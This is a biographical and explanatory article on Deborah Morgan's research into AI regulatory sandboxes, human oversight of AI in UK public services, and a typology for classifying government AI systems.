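# Deborah Morgan: research on AI regulation and on AI in public services

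## Career, training and collaborators

Deborah Morgan researches the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and its use in public services. She was a corporate projects lawyer before she began a doctorate at the University of Bath. By October 2022 she was also working with the public policy researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

Readers mostly meet her name on two publications. She is the only author of a two-page paper of 2023 on regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which a regulator lets selected firms develop or test a product under its supervision, with guidance and sometimes with relaxed rules. Her name also stands second on Straub, Morgan and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence in government* (2022), an article that tries to bring order to the vocabulary scholars use for government AI. The article has had much the larger audience.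 Her entry on the university's research portal, the University of Bath's *Deborah Morgan*, shows 60 citations for it and five for the sandbox paper. (The Deborah Morgan who studies ageing at Swansea University is someone else.)

### From projects law to a doctorate on AI

Morgan's career before her doctorate is known only in outline, from *Deborah Morgan*, her profile at ART-AI, Bath's doctoral centre for AI. She was a corporate projects lawyer (projects lawyers handle the contracts behind large ventures such as power stations and hospitals), and then worked in industry. A growing interest in social policy led her to a master's degree at Cambridge, where she researched the role of technology in education. She then joined ART-AI. The profile gives no dates or employers, so it is unclear how long she practised law. ART-AI attributes her whole career to an interest in both the theory and implementation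 of public policy.

Morgan belongs to the second cohort of PhD students at ART-AI, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, funds the centre. Centres of this kind train each cohort together while each student pursues a separate thesis. ART-AI recruits across disciplines, and its research themes range from engineering applications to "policy-making with and for AI", the theme that fits Morgan's work. An advisory board from industry, defence, law and government monitors the centre's performance. Clive Hollick, a former chair of the board, also sat on the House of Lords select committee on AI.

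The centre aims, according to ART-AI's *Economic and Societal Impact*, to train "specialists with perspectives", people expert in one discipline who also know the wider issues that AI raises. Morgan, a former lawyer, therefore worked among engineers and natural scientists. The centre's publications include papers on sonar surveys of dumped munitions, the ageing of cats' brains, and using machine learning to keep latex balloons in position. A few are closer to Morgan's subject. Huixin Zhong and two co-authors have written about how to apply Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain uses of AI, and Catriona Gray has written about AI governance under the second Trump administration.

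Morgan's supervisors are Hugh Lauder and Julian Padget. Her thesis title begins *The role of anticipatory regulatory instruments within the regulation of AI systems* and describes a comparative study of sandbox schemes. In anticipatory regulation, regulators use trials and dialogue to try to learn about a new technology's risks before harm is widespread or the rules are fixed.

### Research visits

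UKRI's Global Research and Innovation Programme paid for a three-week trip to the United States in April and May 2022, which Morgan described in ART-AI's *Deborah Morgan in the United States*. She met Kathleen Thelen, a political scientist at MIT whose work on how institutions change supplies part of the theory behind her thesis, and called the meeting vital to her PhD. In Washington she visited the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, where she presented her sandbox research in an open session, took questions, and talked with the team that works on AI standards. She also went to a summit in New York on regulatory technology ("RegTech"), which is software that helps with regulation and compliance. Start-ups, large international companies and academics attended, and Morgan expected the contacts to help with her empirical work.

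Morgan had two meetings at the University of Michigan, with Nicholson Price, a law professor, and Ben Green, of the school of public policy. They discussed possible collaboration, particularly on Green's research into human oversight of algorithms. Neither Bath nor ART-AI lists a joint paper with Green, but she later led two papers on oversight.

Her next documented trip was to a more technical event, a Shonan workshop in Japan hosted by the country's National Institute of Informatics from 27 February to 2 March 2023. Padget, her supervisor, organised it with Marina De Vos of ART-AI, Ken Satoh of the host institute and Sabrina Kirrane of the Vienna University of Economics and Business. It covered policy modelling, which roughly means putting rules into a form that a computer can reason with. Legal scholars, logicians and specialists in machine-readable web data worked through real problems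 together. Morgan came to discuss her sandbox research and wrote in ART-AI's *Deborah Morgan's visit to Japan* that the feedback had been very valuable. By the time she wrote this, she had taken part in a project that grew out of the workshop.

In August 2023 Morgan attended the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in Montreal as part of its competitive programme for PhD students, which offers mentoring and money towards attendance. She gave a lightning talk and presented a poster, and the conference published her extended abstract, the two-page sandbox paper, in its proceedings. In ART-AI's *Deborah Morgan accepted into the PhD programme* she called the abstract "a good summary of my work so far", and it is best read as a progress report on a thesis still under way.

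### The Public Policy Programme

Apart from the sandbox paper, Morgan's publications come from her work with the Turing's Public Policy Programme, which researches how government uses and regulates data and AI. Helen Margetts directed the programme until June 2025. The podcast UCL Uncovering Politics introduced Cosmina Dorobantu as the programme's co-director.

The programme's staff do applied work with public bodies as well as academic research. One researcher in its ethics theme has contributed to research with UNICEF, the Council of Europe and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, according to a biography on the Scottish AI Summit's site. Another supports the AI Standards Hub. The Alan Turing Institute also supplied the section on ethics and safety for the 2019 guide to using AI in the public sector, published by the Office for AI and the Government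 Digital Service, as Trendall reported in *Civil Service World*.

The dates of Morgan's involvement have to be inferred from the affiliations on her papers. The October 2022 preprint of *Artificial intelligence in government* already lists her at both the Turing and ART-AI. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023), first posted in March 2023, names the Public Policy Programme. A revised version with the same affiliations cites work from 2024, so the connection lasted at least until then. None of the papers gives her a job title.

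### Collaborators

Jonathan Bright is Morgan's most consistent co-author. His MIT Technology Review speaker biography describes him as the Turing's head of AI for Public Services and of Online Safety. He was previously an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute and edited the journal *Policy & Internet*. Most of Morgan's joint papers are with his AI for Public Services team.

Margetts, the fourth author of *Artificial intelligence in government*, is Professor of Society and the Internet at Oxford. She has a degree in mathematics and worked as a programmer and systems analyst in the private sector before she turned to political science. She told Pearson, in *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*, that as a master's student she noticed nobody teaching public administration ever mentioned computers, and she wanted to find out where the systems were and what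 they did to government. She also said in the interview that the UK has nearly 100 regulators, each dealing with AI in its own sector, while the EU has a central AI Act. Margetts thinks a country needs some of both. Because the UK leaves so much to its regulators, a study of what regulators can learn from sandboxes is useful there.

Vincent Straub led the work on vocabulary. He is first author of *Artificial intelligence in government* and of a shorter follow-up written with a larger team, *A Multidomain Relational Framework to Guide Institutional AI Research and Adoption*.

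Morgan led the work on oversight, with Youmna Hashem as second author on both papers. In the earlier one, *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight* (2022), they and their colleagues criticised the usual picture of a "human in the loop", a person who can step in and correct the machine. They welcomed the idea but objected that hierarchical teams often make the decisions about education, benefits or child welfare, so an arrangement designed for one supervisor may leave out the people who actually do the checking.

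*'Team-in-the-loop'* applies the argument to hospitals in England and Wales. It uses a framework from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied the written and unwritten rules that people in institutions actually follow, to examine what AI might disrupt. For instance, trainee doctors learn to supervise others partly by doing routine work and answering a senior colleague's questions about it, so automating that work could leave the next generation of consultants less able to spot a system's errors. The paper also discusses liability, which seems to reflect Morgan's first profession. It covers the *Bolam* test, the standard from a 1957 English case that measures a doctor's care against a responsible body of fellow practitioners, and how liability is divided when several specialists decide together. The paper draws mainly on published literature, and Morgan and colleagues present it as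 a direction for research that still needs empirical work.

Saba Esnaashari brought training in computer science and economics to the team. Her projects, which she describes in Terrapinn's *Saba Esnaashari*, illustrate the team's daily work. She has worked with the Department for Transport on a tool that uses language models to help civil servants analyse consultation responses. With the London borough of Camden, she explored algorithms for allocating scarce social resources and for predicting early which families are in trouble. She also helped the General Medical Council, which keeps the UK's register of doctors, design and analyse a survey of how doctors see AI. Esnaashari, Hashem and colleagues (2025) published results from 929 doctors in *Exploring doctors' perspectives on generative-AI and diagnostic-decision-support systems*, with Morgan as fourth author.

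Another of the group's surveys, *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector*, covers professionals across UK public services. Florence Enock is its second author, after Bright.

John Francis led the group's most technical paper, which is also the furthest from Morgan's own field. In *Unsupervised feature extraction of aerial images*, Francis, Bright and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on more than 200,000 aerial image patches of Cambridge, Gloucester and Oxford. They then grouped 334 road segments with repeated injury collisions by how the segments look from above, so that safety experts could plan similar remedies for similar places. One group of the Gloucester segments had roundabouts and a high rate of motorcycle collisions. Francis and colleagues caution that their simple method probably misses relevant features and that an expert is often needed to interpret such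 groupings.

### Publications and current position

One further joint work is *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), an estimate of how much of central government's routine dealings with citizens AI could automate. It drew some press attention, and Bright commented on its findings in Computer Weekly's *Turing Institute*. The main publications, in order of first appearance within each year, are these:

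| First appeared | Work | Morgan's place among the authors | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Straub and colleagues, on the vocabulary of government AI | Second of four | Preprint; *Government Information Quarterly*, November 2023 |
| Late 2022 | *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight* | First of four | Preprint; site of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS |
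| March 2023 | Morgan and colleagues, on oversight by clinical teams | First of six | Preprint |
| June 2023 | *A Multidomain Relational Framework* | Second of six | *CEUR Workshop Proceedings* |
| July 2023 | Francis and colleagues, on hazardous roads | Fifth of six | *Scientific Reports* |
| August 2023 | Extended abstract on regulatory sandboxes | Sole author | AIES proceedings |
| March 2024 | *AI for bureaucratic productivity* | One of several | Preprint |
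| 2025 (journal version) | *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* | One of several | *Digital Government: Research and Practice* |
| July 2025 | Esnaashari and colleagues, on doctors | Fourth of six | *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* |

The University of Bath portal lists only five of these and omits both papers on oversight, which Morgan led. Author order is a rough guide to who did what, but it suggests that her own interests lie in oversight and sandboxes. She is first author on the oversight papers and sole author on sandboxes, while on the rest she is part of a team that others led.

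Where Morgan works now is harder to establish. ART-AI's undated profile describes the comparison of sandboxes as future work, so it was presumably written before she did that work. The paper on doctors lists its six authors' affiliations as the Turing, the University of Bath and a blockchain research institute at the University of Lucerne. Bath includes the paper among Morgan's outputs, so the Bath affiliation is very probably hers. But the survey behind it closed in January 2024, and papers often keep the affiliations their authors had when they did the work. ART-AI's list of publications runs into 2026 but includes nothing by her after July 2025. Neither Bath's portal nor ART-AI records a completed thesis or a later post.

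## Doctoral research on regulatory sandboxes for AI

Morgan's thesis asks what regulatory sandboxes can add to the regulation of AI. Governments adopted sandboxes well before anyone knew how much regulators learned from them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, announced its sandbox in 2015, and more than 50 countries have since set up sandboxes for financial technology, or "fintech". By 2023 there were about 100 sandboxes, in fields including driverless vehicles and legal practice. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University in Washington, gives these figures in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a sceptical review of the first ten years.

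### How a sandbox works

When the FCA opened its sandbox to applicants in 2016, it advertised a "safe space" where firms could test new products while consumers kept appropriate protection. For example, a start-up with software that decides who should get a small loan would normally need a licence before lending, and it might not know how the rules apply to a decision that no human makes. If it applies to the sandbox, the FCA asks whether the product is really new, whether consumers could benefit from it, and whether the firm needs a sandbox to test it.

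An accepted firm then agrees a test plan with the regulator, covering how many customers can take part, how long the test runs, what the firm has to measure and what happens to customers if the software goes wrong. The FCA can grant a restricted licence for the test and waive some of its own rules, but not an Act of Parliament. During the test, the firm deals with real customers while FCA staff follow the results and answer questions. Much of a sandbox's cost comes from this stage, because every firm gets individual attention.

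When the firm leaves the sandbox, it must in theory either meet the ordinary rules in full or withdraw the product. The regulator has seen how the product affects real people and which rules hindered it, and can use that knowledge to rewrite its guidance or change a rule for every firm. This last step matters most for Morgan's research.

Many schemes called regulatory sandboxes don't relax any rules. In the sandbox run by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), staff help organisations work out how data protection law applies to a new product, and the law stays in force throughout. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses, calls a scheme that only gives guidance within existing rules an "advisory sandbox", and reserves the term "regulatory sandbox" for schemes that temporarily change or switch off a legal requirement. The OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes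 in artificial intelligence* (2023) likewise describes participating firms as obtaining a waiver. Arguments about sandboxes often go wrong by missing this distinction, since an objection to suspending consumer protection has little force against a scheme that only offers advice.

### Morgan's question and design

In her project summary for ART-AI, Morgan describes sandboxes as one kind of anticipatory regulatory instrument. She suggests that such instruments could help regulators anticipate the risks of AI systems and may also build their capacity, knowledge and contact with the people affected. She wants to examine these propositions, which concern the effects on regulators rather than the success of firms.

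Morgan planned to compare existing schemes by studying their methods, design and use. She intended to "isolate the causal dimensions" that make them differ, consider how the surrounding regulatory system influences them, and then test the analysis through empirical research. After her US visit in 2022, she told ART-AI that she would "hopefully" compare sandboxes in the financial and data sectors. Neither account names particular schemes or countries.

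Sandboxes in finance and data protection are useful to compare because the two kinds of regulator differ in how much they control market entry. A financial firm usually needs permission before it can trade, so a sandbox can be its way into the market. Data protection law applies to almost every organisation, but nobody needs a licence from the ICO to write software, so organisations in the ICO's sandbox mainly get advice.

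The same contrast makes causes hard to isolate. If the FCA learned more from its sandbox than the ICO did, the reason might be the waivers, the licensing system, the size of the budget or the sort of firm that applies, and two cases are too few to tell which. It would help to add schemes from other countries, such as Norway's sandbox for AI and privacy and Singapore's fintech sandbox, which has considered financial uses of AI.

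### Thelen's theory of gradual change

Morgan calls Kathleen Thelen's work on institutional change "a key theory" of her research, but does not explain in her account of the US visit how she applies it. The theory is well known, and its relevance to a study of sandboxes is fairly easy to see.

Political scientists used to explain institutional change mostly through shocks. Institutions stayed put for decades until a war or a crash broke them open, and then they settled again. Thelen, writing with Wolfgang Streeck and later with James Mahoney, argued that institutions also change a great deal in quiet times, through small steps that add up. She and Mahoney distinguish four ways in which this happens:

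- **Displacement:** new rules replace the old ones.
- **Layering:** lawmakers add new rules beside or on top of the old ones, and the additions gradually alter how the whole works.
- **Drift:** the rules stay the same while the world changes around them, so their effects change.
- **Conversion:** the rules stay the same, but people put them to a new purpose.

Mahoney and Thelen also explain when to expect each kind of change, based on whether defenders of the existing rules can block reform and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing those rules. When defenders are strong and discretion is limited, layering is more likely, because reformers cannot remove or reinterpret the old rule and have to add new ones alongside it. Drift is more likely when defenders are strong and discretion is wide. When defenders are weak, conversion is more likely if discretion is wide, and displacement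 if it is limited.

The theory suggests several things an AI sandbox might do. Laws that predate chatbots are drifting, because they now govern products their drafters did not foresee. A sandbox with waivers adds a layer of special terms for a few firms alongside the general law. An advisory sandbox may be closer to conversion, if staff who work through one case after another come to read an old duty in a new way. A researcher could look for evidence of each by comparing a regulator's guidance, staffing and enforcement before and after a scheme.

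The theory also suggests why similar schemes might turn out differently. Data protection law consists largely of broad principles that leave room for interpretation, so advice can achieve a lot. A detailed financial rulebook leaves less room, and a firm whose plans conflict with it may need a waiver. This is only a hypothesis, and Thelen's categories are limited as evidence because almost any change fits one of them in hindsight. A comparison would have to define in advance what counts as layering and what counts as no change.

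Morgan's published accounts of the thesis describe its plan. Neither Bath's research portal nor ART-AI's list of publications includes a full paper with results from the comparison, and the two-page conference abstract from 2023 was written midway through the project. Evidence on whether sandboxes work has to come from other researchers.

### Ten years of evidence

Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor, argued for AI sandboxes on the Oxford Law Blogs (2023) because legislation is slow and regulators can adjust a sandbox much faster. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and in May 2023 the Act was not expected to become binding before 2025 or 2026. Ringe also expected sandboxes to bring products to market sooner, catch dangers to consumers in a controlled setting, and let regulators and firms learn from each other.

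The evidence for the first of these benefits is decent, at least in finance. Economists from the Bank for International Settlements studied firms in the FCA's sandbox and concluded that it helped young fintech companies raise capital and spurred innovation. They could not rule out that investors simply treated admission as a sign of approval. They also cautioned that their results did not show that sandboxes benefit society overall, since running one often costs public money and regulators have other aims, such as consumer welfare and financial stability.

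Allen bases her critique on that gap. Researchers have counted the money that sandbox firms raised and the patents they obtained, but neither number measures whether regulation improved. In 2017 the FCA reported that its own scheme had brought faster launches, easier access to finance, more products tested and better consumer safeguards. Allen points out that the first three mainly benefit the firms. The FCA's evidence for the fourth was partly that it had worked with firms on tailor-made safeguards, which shows that safeguards existed but not how well they worked.

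She doubts that regulators learn much in any case. Only firms that want to be in a sandbox apply, so the regulator doesn't see companies that designed their products to comply from the start, or companies that insist the law does not cover them. The second group may well be more dangerous. This is a good objection to using a sandbox to estimate how much harm a technology does across a market. It matters less if the regulator wants to find out where a rule is unclear, because a single well-chosen firm can reveal that.

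Allen's other worry about learning is capture, the tendency of regulators to put an industry's interests ahead of the public's. A regulator that has chosen a firm and guided it through a trial wants the firm to succeed. Deirdre Ahern, another law professor, has called such a regulator a "cheerleader". The regulator may also depend on the firm to explain its own technology, and may be reluctant to share bad news with other regulators. It could reduce the danger by employing its own technical staff and keeping in regular contact with independent researchers and consumer groups, though both cost money.

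Her best evidence comes from Canada, where Doug Sarro studied how provincial securities regulators handled crypto trading platforms. The platforms were meant to eventually comply in full. When they could not, the regulators extended their exemptions rather than close businesses that by then had staff and customers. Sarro also found that the regulators mostly acted on risks that resembled familiar ones from the securities business, or waited until consumers had suffered serious and public harm. This is close to the opposite of anticipatory regulation. The evidence covers one country and one unusually troubled industry, but the problem is not specific to crypto, because any firm becomes harder to shut down as it grows.

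A 2019 report for the United Nations and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without live testing, and that an office that answers firms' questions might achieve similar results for less. Nearly two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. Allen infers that most of a sandbox's benefit comes from the advice and that the waivers are largely unnecessary. She is probably right for many firms, but advice doesn't help where the law plainly forbids a product that might be safe, and a regulator can't learn how that product performs in the market unless someone allows it onto the market.

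Allen adds that AI needs no such help. She cites Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, who argue that loosening the rules makes most sense in industries with little innovation, and AI has attracted enormous investment without looser rules. This point still holds, but her separate argument that generative AI has little to offer is out of date. It relies on evidence from 2024 and early 2025, including a model that could not count the letters in "strawberry", and the technology has improved a lot since. More useful AI strengthens the case for letting people have it, though it does not make a waiver any safer. Allen would rather regulators made new technology meet existing standards, even if this slows it down.

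None of this research measures how a scheme changes the regulator that runs it, which is what Morgan set out to study. Sarro's work comes closest, and his findings are discouraging.

### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running, alone or jointly with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. Six days before it, an amending law dated 8 July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect. It postponed the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to a law firm's briefing, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and the European Parliament's summary. The amending law also allows the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, to set up a sandbox for the whole Union.

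Whether firms will want to join is uncertain. National authorities cannot waive the Act's requirements for a participant, so the schemes are closer to the ICO's model than to the FCA's. A company that completes one also gets no legal presumption that its product complies. It can get that presumption by following the EU's harmonised technical standards, where these exist, without showing a regulator an unfinished product. Companies with trade secrets may prefer that route.

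A sandbox participant that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act, although it remains liable for any damage it causes. It also receives a report on what it did, which can speed up the later assessment of its product. These benefits may be worth months of cooperation to a small company that cannot afford specialist lawyers. A large company can buy the advice elsewhere, so the authorities may end up learning mostly from small firms.

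Coordination is the harder problem, because each member state runs its own scheme but a product sold in one is usually sold in others. Financial regulators have already tried to test products across borders through the Global Financial Innovation Network. Its first round, which opened in October 2020, involved 23 regulators and drew 38 applications. Nine firms passed the assessment and two reached live testing. Allen reports that there has been no second round. Firms had to meet the separate rules of every country they applied to, and the lead regulators had a heavy administrative workload.

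EU countries have an advantage here because the AI Act is the same law in all of them. A Union-level sandbox could also spare firms some of the duplication. Neither helps much with staffing, because an authority that is short of people who understand AI will be short of them in its sandbox too. The extra year gives governments time to hire, but they could also use it to postpone hiring.

### The UK's AI Growth Lab

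The UK has no general AI law, and its plans for sandboxes go further than the EU's in that ministers want the power to switch rules off. In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued a call for evidence, *AI Growth Lab* (2025), which proposed a sandbox across the whole economy for AI products that current regulation holds back, with targeted changes to the rules and careful monitoring. According to the law firm Wiggin, the government intended to rule out changes to some protections, including consumer rights, safety, workers' protections and intellectual property. DSIT asked whether a single government lab should run all the sandboxes or a lead regulator should run each one.

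In *What the AI Growth Lab gets right*, the Royal Statistical Society thought the Lab would encourage learning across sectors. However, it thought the main obstacles to adopting AI were missing skills, data that is not ready to use and the difficulty of matching data to what AI can do. A waiver would not remove these obstacles. In the House of Lords in March 2026, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules that nobody could modify. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that the Lab would have safeguards built in (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 26th March 2026*).

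The Lab has since split into two parts. Only one exists, and it only gives advice. The government announced it in June 2026 and chose legal services as the first sector, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026). Taking part is not approval, and every legal requirement still applies. Applications opened on 3 August, and four regulators, including the ICO and the Solicitors Regulation Authority, provide support, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026). MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026) reported that applications closed on 27 September and that the first group will have around 10 to 12 participants, who get free help for up to nine months.

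The part that would change rules needs new legislation. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's programme for Parliament, had no dedicated AI bill but did include a Regulating for Growth Bill with sandbox powers for the whole economy, as the law firm Lewis Silkin noted in *King's Speech 2026* (2026). In September the Chancellor, John Healey, promised that the powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026).

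The UK government's guide for businesses describes how these sandboxes would run. The government first identifies a law that blocks a product and legislates for a sandbox. Firms then apply, agree the scope and safeguards, and test their products in the live market for a limited time. The authorities can pause or stop the tests. If the evidence is good, ministers can ask Parliament to make the legal change permanent.

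That last stage partly addresses the Canadian problem. A permanent change in the law would have to be made in public and would cover every firm, whereas Canada's regulators kept special terms in place for a few. But ministers would face much the same pressure. By the time they decide, the firms in the trial will have customers and investors, and the department weighing the evidence will belong to a government that set up the scheme to promote growth. The guide includes a promise to share lessons from the trials, but no promise of an independent evaluation.

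A smaller scheme is more closely related to Morgan's question. On 23 November 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, announced a sandbox for digital mental health technologies in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026). The sandbox's stated purpose is to explore how regulators can effectively evaluate the safety approaches in such products.

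## A common vocabulary for AI in government

Regulators who want to share what they learned from a sandbox trial need terms that engineers, lawyers and other regulators will understand in the same way, and AI often lacks them. Straub and colleagues wrote *Artificial intelligence in government* because they thought social scientists and engineers were describing the same systems in separate vocabularies. Some terms are near-duplicates, such as "comprehensibility", "intelligibility" and "understandability". Others mean different things in different fields. A machine-learning researcher may treat "fairness" as a number, such as the gap between two groups' error rates, while a lawyer may want to know whether a person could challenge the decision.

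They were also dissatisfied with existing frameworks. Many of these classify systems by a single concept, such as automation or explainability. The OECD and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have broader frameworks, but these treat technical and social matters separately. For example, they list whether a model's output is explainable separately from whether its users can understand and contest that output. Straub and colleagues reject this split and define "AI-GOV", their abbreviation for AI-based systems for government, as the software together with the people who operate it and the institution around it.

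According to the article's contribution statement, Straub developed the framework and wrote the first draft. Morgan and Bright reviewed and commented on that draft, and Bright also supervised the project. Margetts commented on the final version and secured the funding.

### How the team collected its terms

The team chose seven highly cited articles on AI and government and used their 12 keywords as search terms. It searched Google Scholar in March 2023 and again in May, took the first 1,000 results and kept the most cited quarter. After removing books, and articles from journals in biology and the physical sciences, the team had 92 articles. Adding the seven starting articles brought the total to 99.

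A program called YAKE! then used statistical features of the text to pick ten keywords from each article. From these 990 candidates, the researchers kept only words for an idea or quality that could describe government AI. They also read every abstract for terms the program had missed, and ended with a list of 69.

To see how the terms related, the team linked any two that occurred together and gave more weight to pairs that did so often relative to how common each term was. Five terms, including "judgment" and "expertise", had no links. An algorithm sorted the other 64 into five clusters of terms more closely linked to one another than to the rest. The team named the three largest "societal and public expectations" (23 terms), "ethical implications of intelligence" (22) and "epistemic validation concerns" (10, including "transparency" and "trust"). The other two have nine terms between them,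 and the team doubted that they represent real research areas.

The 64 terms have 120 links, about 6% of the 2,016 possible. This is consistent with scholars working apart, but the method could also produce the same pattern because it found so few terms per article. "Explainability", for example, occurs only three times but is among the ten most frequent terms. The program's settings also limited it to single words, so a phrase such as "automation bias" could be included only if a researcher noticed it. Engineers' vocabulary is less well covered, because 51 of the 69 journals that supplied terms were in the social sciences and humanities, compared with 14 technical venues.

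The 2022 preprint counted 107 terms. The most likely reason for the drop to 69 is a new method, since the search that produced the lower count took place months after the preprint appeared. An appendix to the revised preprint still describes what seems to be the older procedure. Under that procedure, the team first chose three domains (operational, epistemic and normative), then searched for literature on each and selected articles by hand.

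The three domains came before the five clusters in the keyword analysis, so the clusters can't be the source of the three concepts that the article proposes. The clusters illustrate the fragmentation, but the case for these particular concepts depends on the article's argument.

### Three concepts and a typology

The paper is about consistent terminology, but its own names for the three concepts are inconsistent. The published abstract uses operational fitness, epistemic alignment and normative divergence. The body of the revised preprint, which contains the full definitions, still uses "epistemic completeness" and "normative salience" for the last two, and in one place "normative variance".

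Operational fitness has two parts. One is how far a government system that includes AI meets written standards for how such a system should be built, organised and run in its setting. The other is how far it can be expected to do better than other agents, human or machine, at a particular cognitive task.

Epistemic alignment is the degree to which information about the system's make-up and functions meets written standards for sharing knowledge. It is meant to show whether claims about operational fitness are justified.

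Normative divergence compares the system's observed behaviour, including its consequences, with formal institutional standards and with what affected parties, including developers, officials and citizens, find acceptable. The preprint defines the concept as a degree of agreement with these expectations, but its scale runs from low (good agreement) to high (poor agreement), which matches the published name but not the definition.

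In the typology, each concept becomes a dimension with three levels, which gives 27 possible combinations. Straub and colleagues attach existing or emerging standards to each dimension:

| Dimension | Levels | What the last level means | Examples of standards attached in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational fitness | Basic, intermediate, advanced | The system meets every benchmark, including those for safety, reliability and usability | ISO/IEC documents on classification performance, the robustness of neural networks, and bias; model cards |
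| Epistemic alignment | Nominal, dispersed, uniform | Information meets every benchmark, and all affected parties have complete knowledge | UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard; IEEE 7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems; datasheets |
| Normative divergence | Low, moderate, high | The system does not consistently meet written standards of acceptable behaviour | New Zealand's Algorithm Charter; Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment; the UK's survey of public attitudes to data and AI |

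ISO, IEC and IEEE are international bodies that publish technical standards. Model cards are short documents that record what a model is for and how well it performs, and datasheets do the same for data.

Normative divergence has the weakest connection to standards. Engineers can test classification performance in a laboratory, but they can't use a national opinion survey to establish whether one system is acceptable to the people it affects. Straub and colleagues acknowledge that this dimension is the hardest to standardise, because norms differ between places and can change quickly.

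Their two main examples are complex lethal autonomous weapons and the system that suggests "related links" to visitors on GOV.UK, the government's website. They classify both as having advanced operational fitness. The weapons have nominal epistemic alignment and high normative divergence, while the links system has dispersed epistemic alignment and low normative divergence.

### An illustration: ranking benefit claims

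An invented case shows better how the scoring would work, because neither example involves a decision about an individual citizen. Suppose a welfare department receives 10,000 benefit claims a month and has time to check 500. It buys a system that ranks claims by how likely they are to contain an error, and staff check the top 500.

To assess operational fitness, the department could compare the system with experienced staff. If staff find 60 errors when they choose the claims themselves and 110 when they follow the system's ranking, the system is better at choosing claims. If it is also safe, but nobody has tested whether it still works after the benefit rules change, its fitness is probably intermediate.

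Epistemic alignment is harder to rate. The supplier knows how the model works, caseworkers see a score without reasons, and claimants do not know that a score exists. This unequal knowledge suggests a rating of "dispersed". But a dispersed system must also exceed the main benchmarks for transparency and explainability. A score without reasons is unlikely to do that, which suggests "nominal" instead.

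Suppose the ranking leads staff to check single parents twice as often as other claimants. If this breaks equality law, normative divergence is high. If it is lawful and only some of the people affected object, divergence is moderate. None of the levels fits if it is lawful but everyone affected, including staff, thinks it is wrong, because "moderate" requires a difference of opinion and "high" requires a breach of written standards.

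### The companion paper

*A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (Straub, Morgan and colleagues, 2023), a shorter position paper, examines why the vocabularies remain separate. It discusses two leading conferences on AI and society that aim to bring disciplines together: AIES, where Morgan later presented her sandbox research, and FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency. But an earlier review of four years of FAccT papers found that quantitative work on fairness was displacing discussion of wider policy.

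Other critics had blamed corporate funding and the influence of a few elite institutions. Straub and colleagues accept that these affect what people study, but add a theoretical cause, which they call the "relational problem". Researchers lack agreed definitions and, more seriously, a clear account of how their concepts relate to each other. A team can therefore publish a new measure of fairness without considering how it relates to people's welfare or whether anyone can interpret the model.

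They address this by sorting concepts into three domains. The operational domain contains properties that are fairly easy to measure, such as accuracy and reliability. The epistemic domain covers what people can know about a system, including its transparency and whether others can reproduce its results. The normative domain contains values and entitlements, such as justice and privacy. A researcher considers all three domains, chooses the concepts that matter for the system, and only then decides how to measure them.

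For a system that recommends pages on a government website, this means checking whether people with old devices can use it and whether it relies on users' personal data, as well as how accurate it is. The right methods also depend on the stakes. Good documentation may be enough for a system that suggests links on a local government site, but a health service using a similar system to recommend medicines might also need to require that a person check the output.

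The paper adds the diagnosis and a simpler tool, a checklist that needs no scores and can be applied to one system, a group of similar systems or all government AI. The paper doesn't claim to have found better definitions. But the checklist requires very little, and a team could name one concept from each domain and carry on as before. The paper ends with ten open questions, including how far scholars have to agree on which domain a concept belongs to and how to measure the strength of the relations between concepts. The relational problem will remain largely unsolved until someone works out how to measure that strength.

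### Reliability, overlap and use

Two assessors could easily score the same system differently on the typology's scales. The levels refer to "critical benchmarks" that outside standards have to set. Straub and colleagues used public attitude surveys to place their own examples where they could, and otherwise relied on their own interpretation. In the benefits case, assessors with the same data would probably agree on how many errors the system finds, but they would be less likely to agree on normative divergence, because the answer depends on whether they ask claimants, caseworkers or taxpayers.

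A newer typology avoids much of this difficulty by asking only how a system works. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, propose five classes:

- **Hand-coded:** people write the rules.
- **Glass-box:** the system learns its rules from data, and experts can inspect them.
- **Black-box:** the system learns rules that even experts cannot usefully inspect.
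- **General-purpose:** a developer trains the system for broad use, and others adapt it to particular tasks, as with ChatGPT.
- **Agentic:** the system pursues goals and acts over time with some autonomy.

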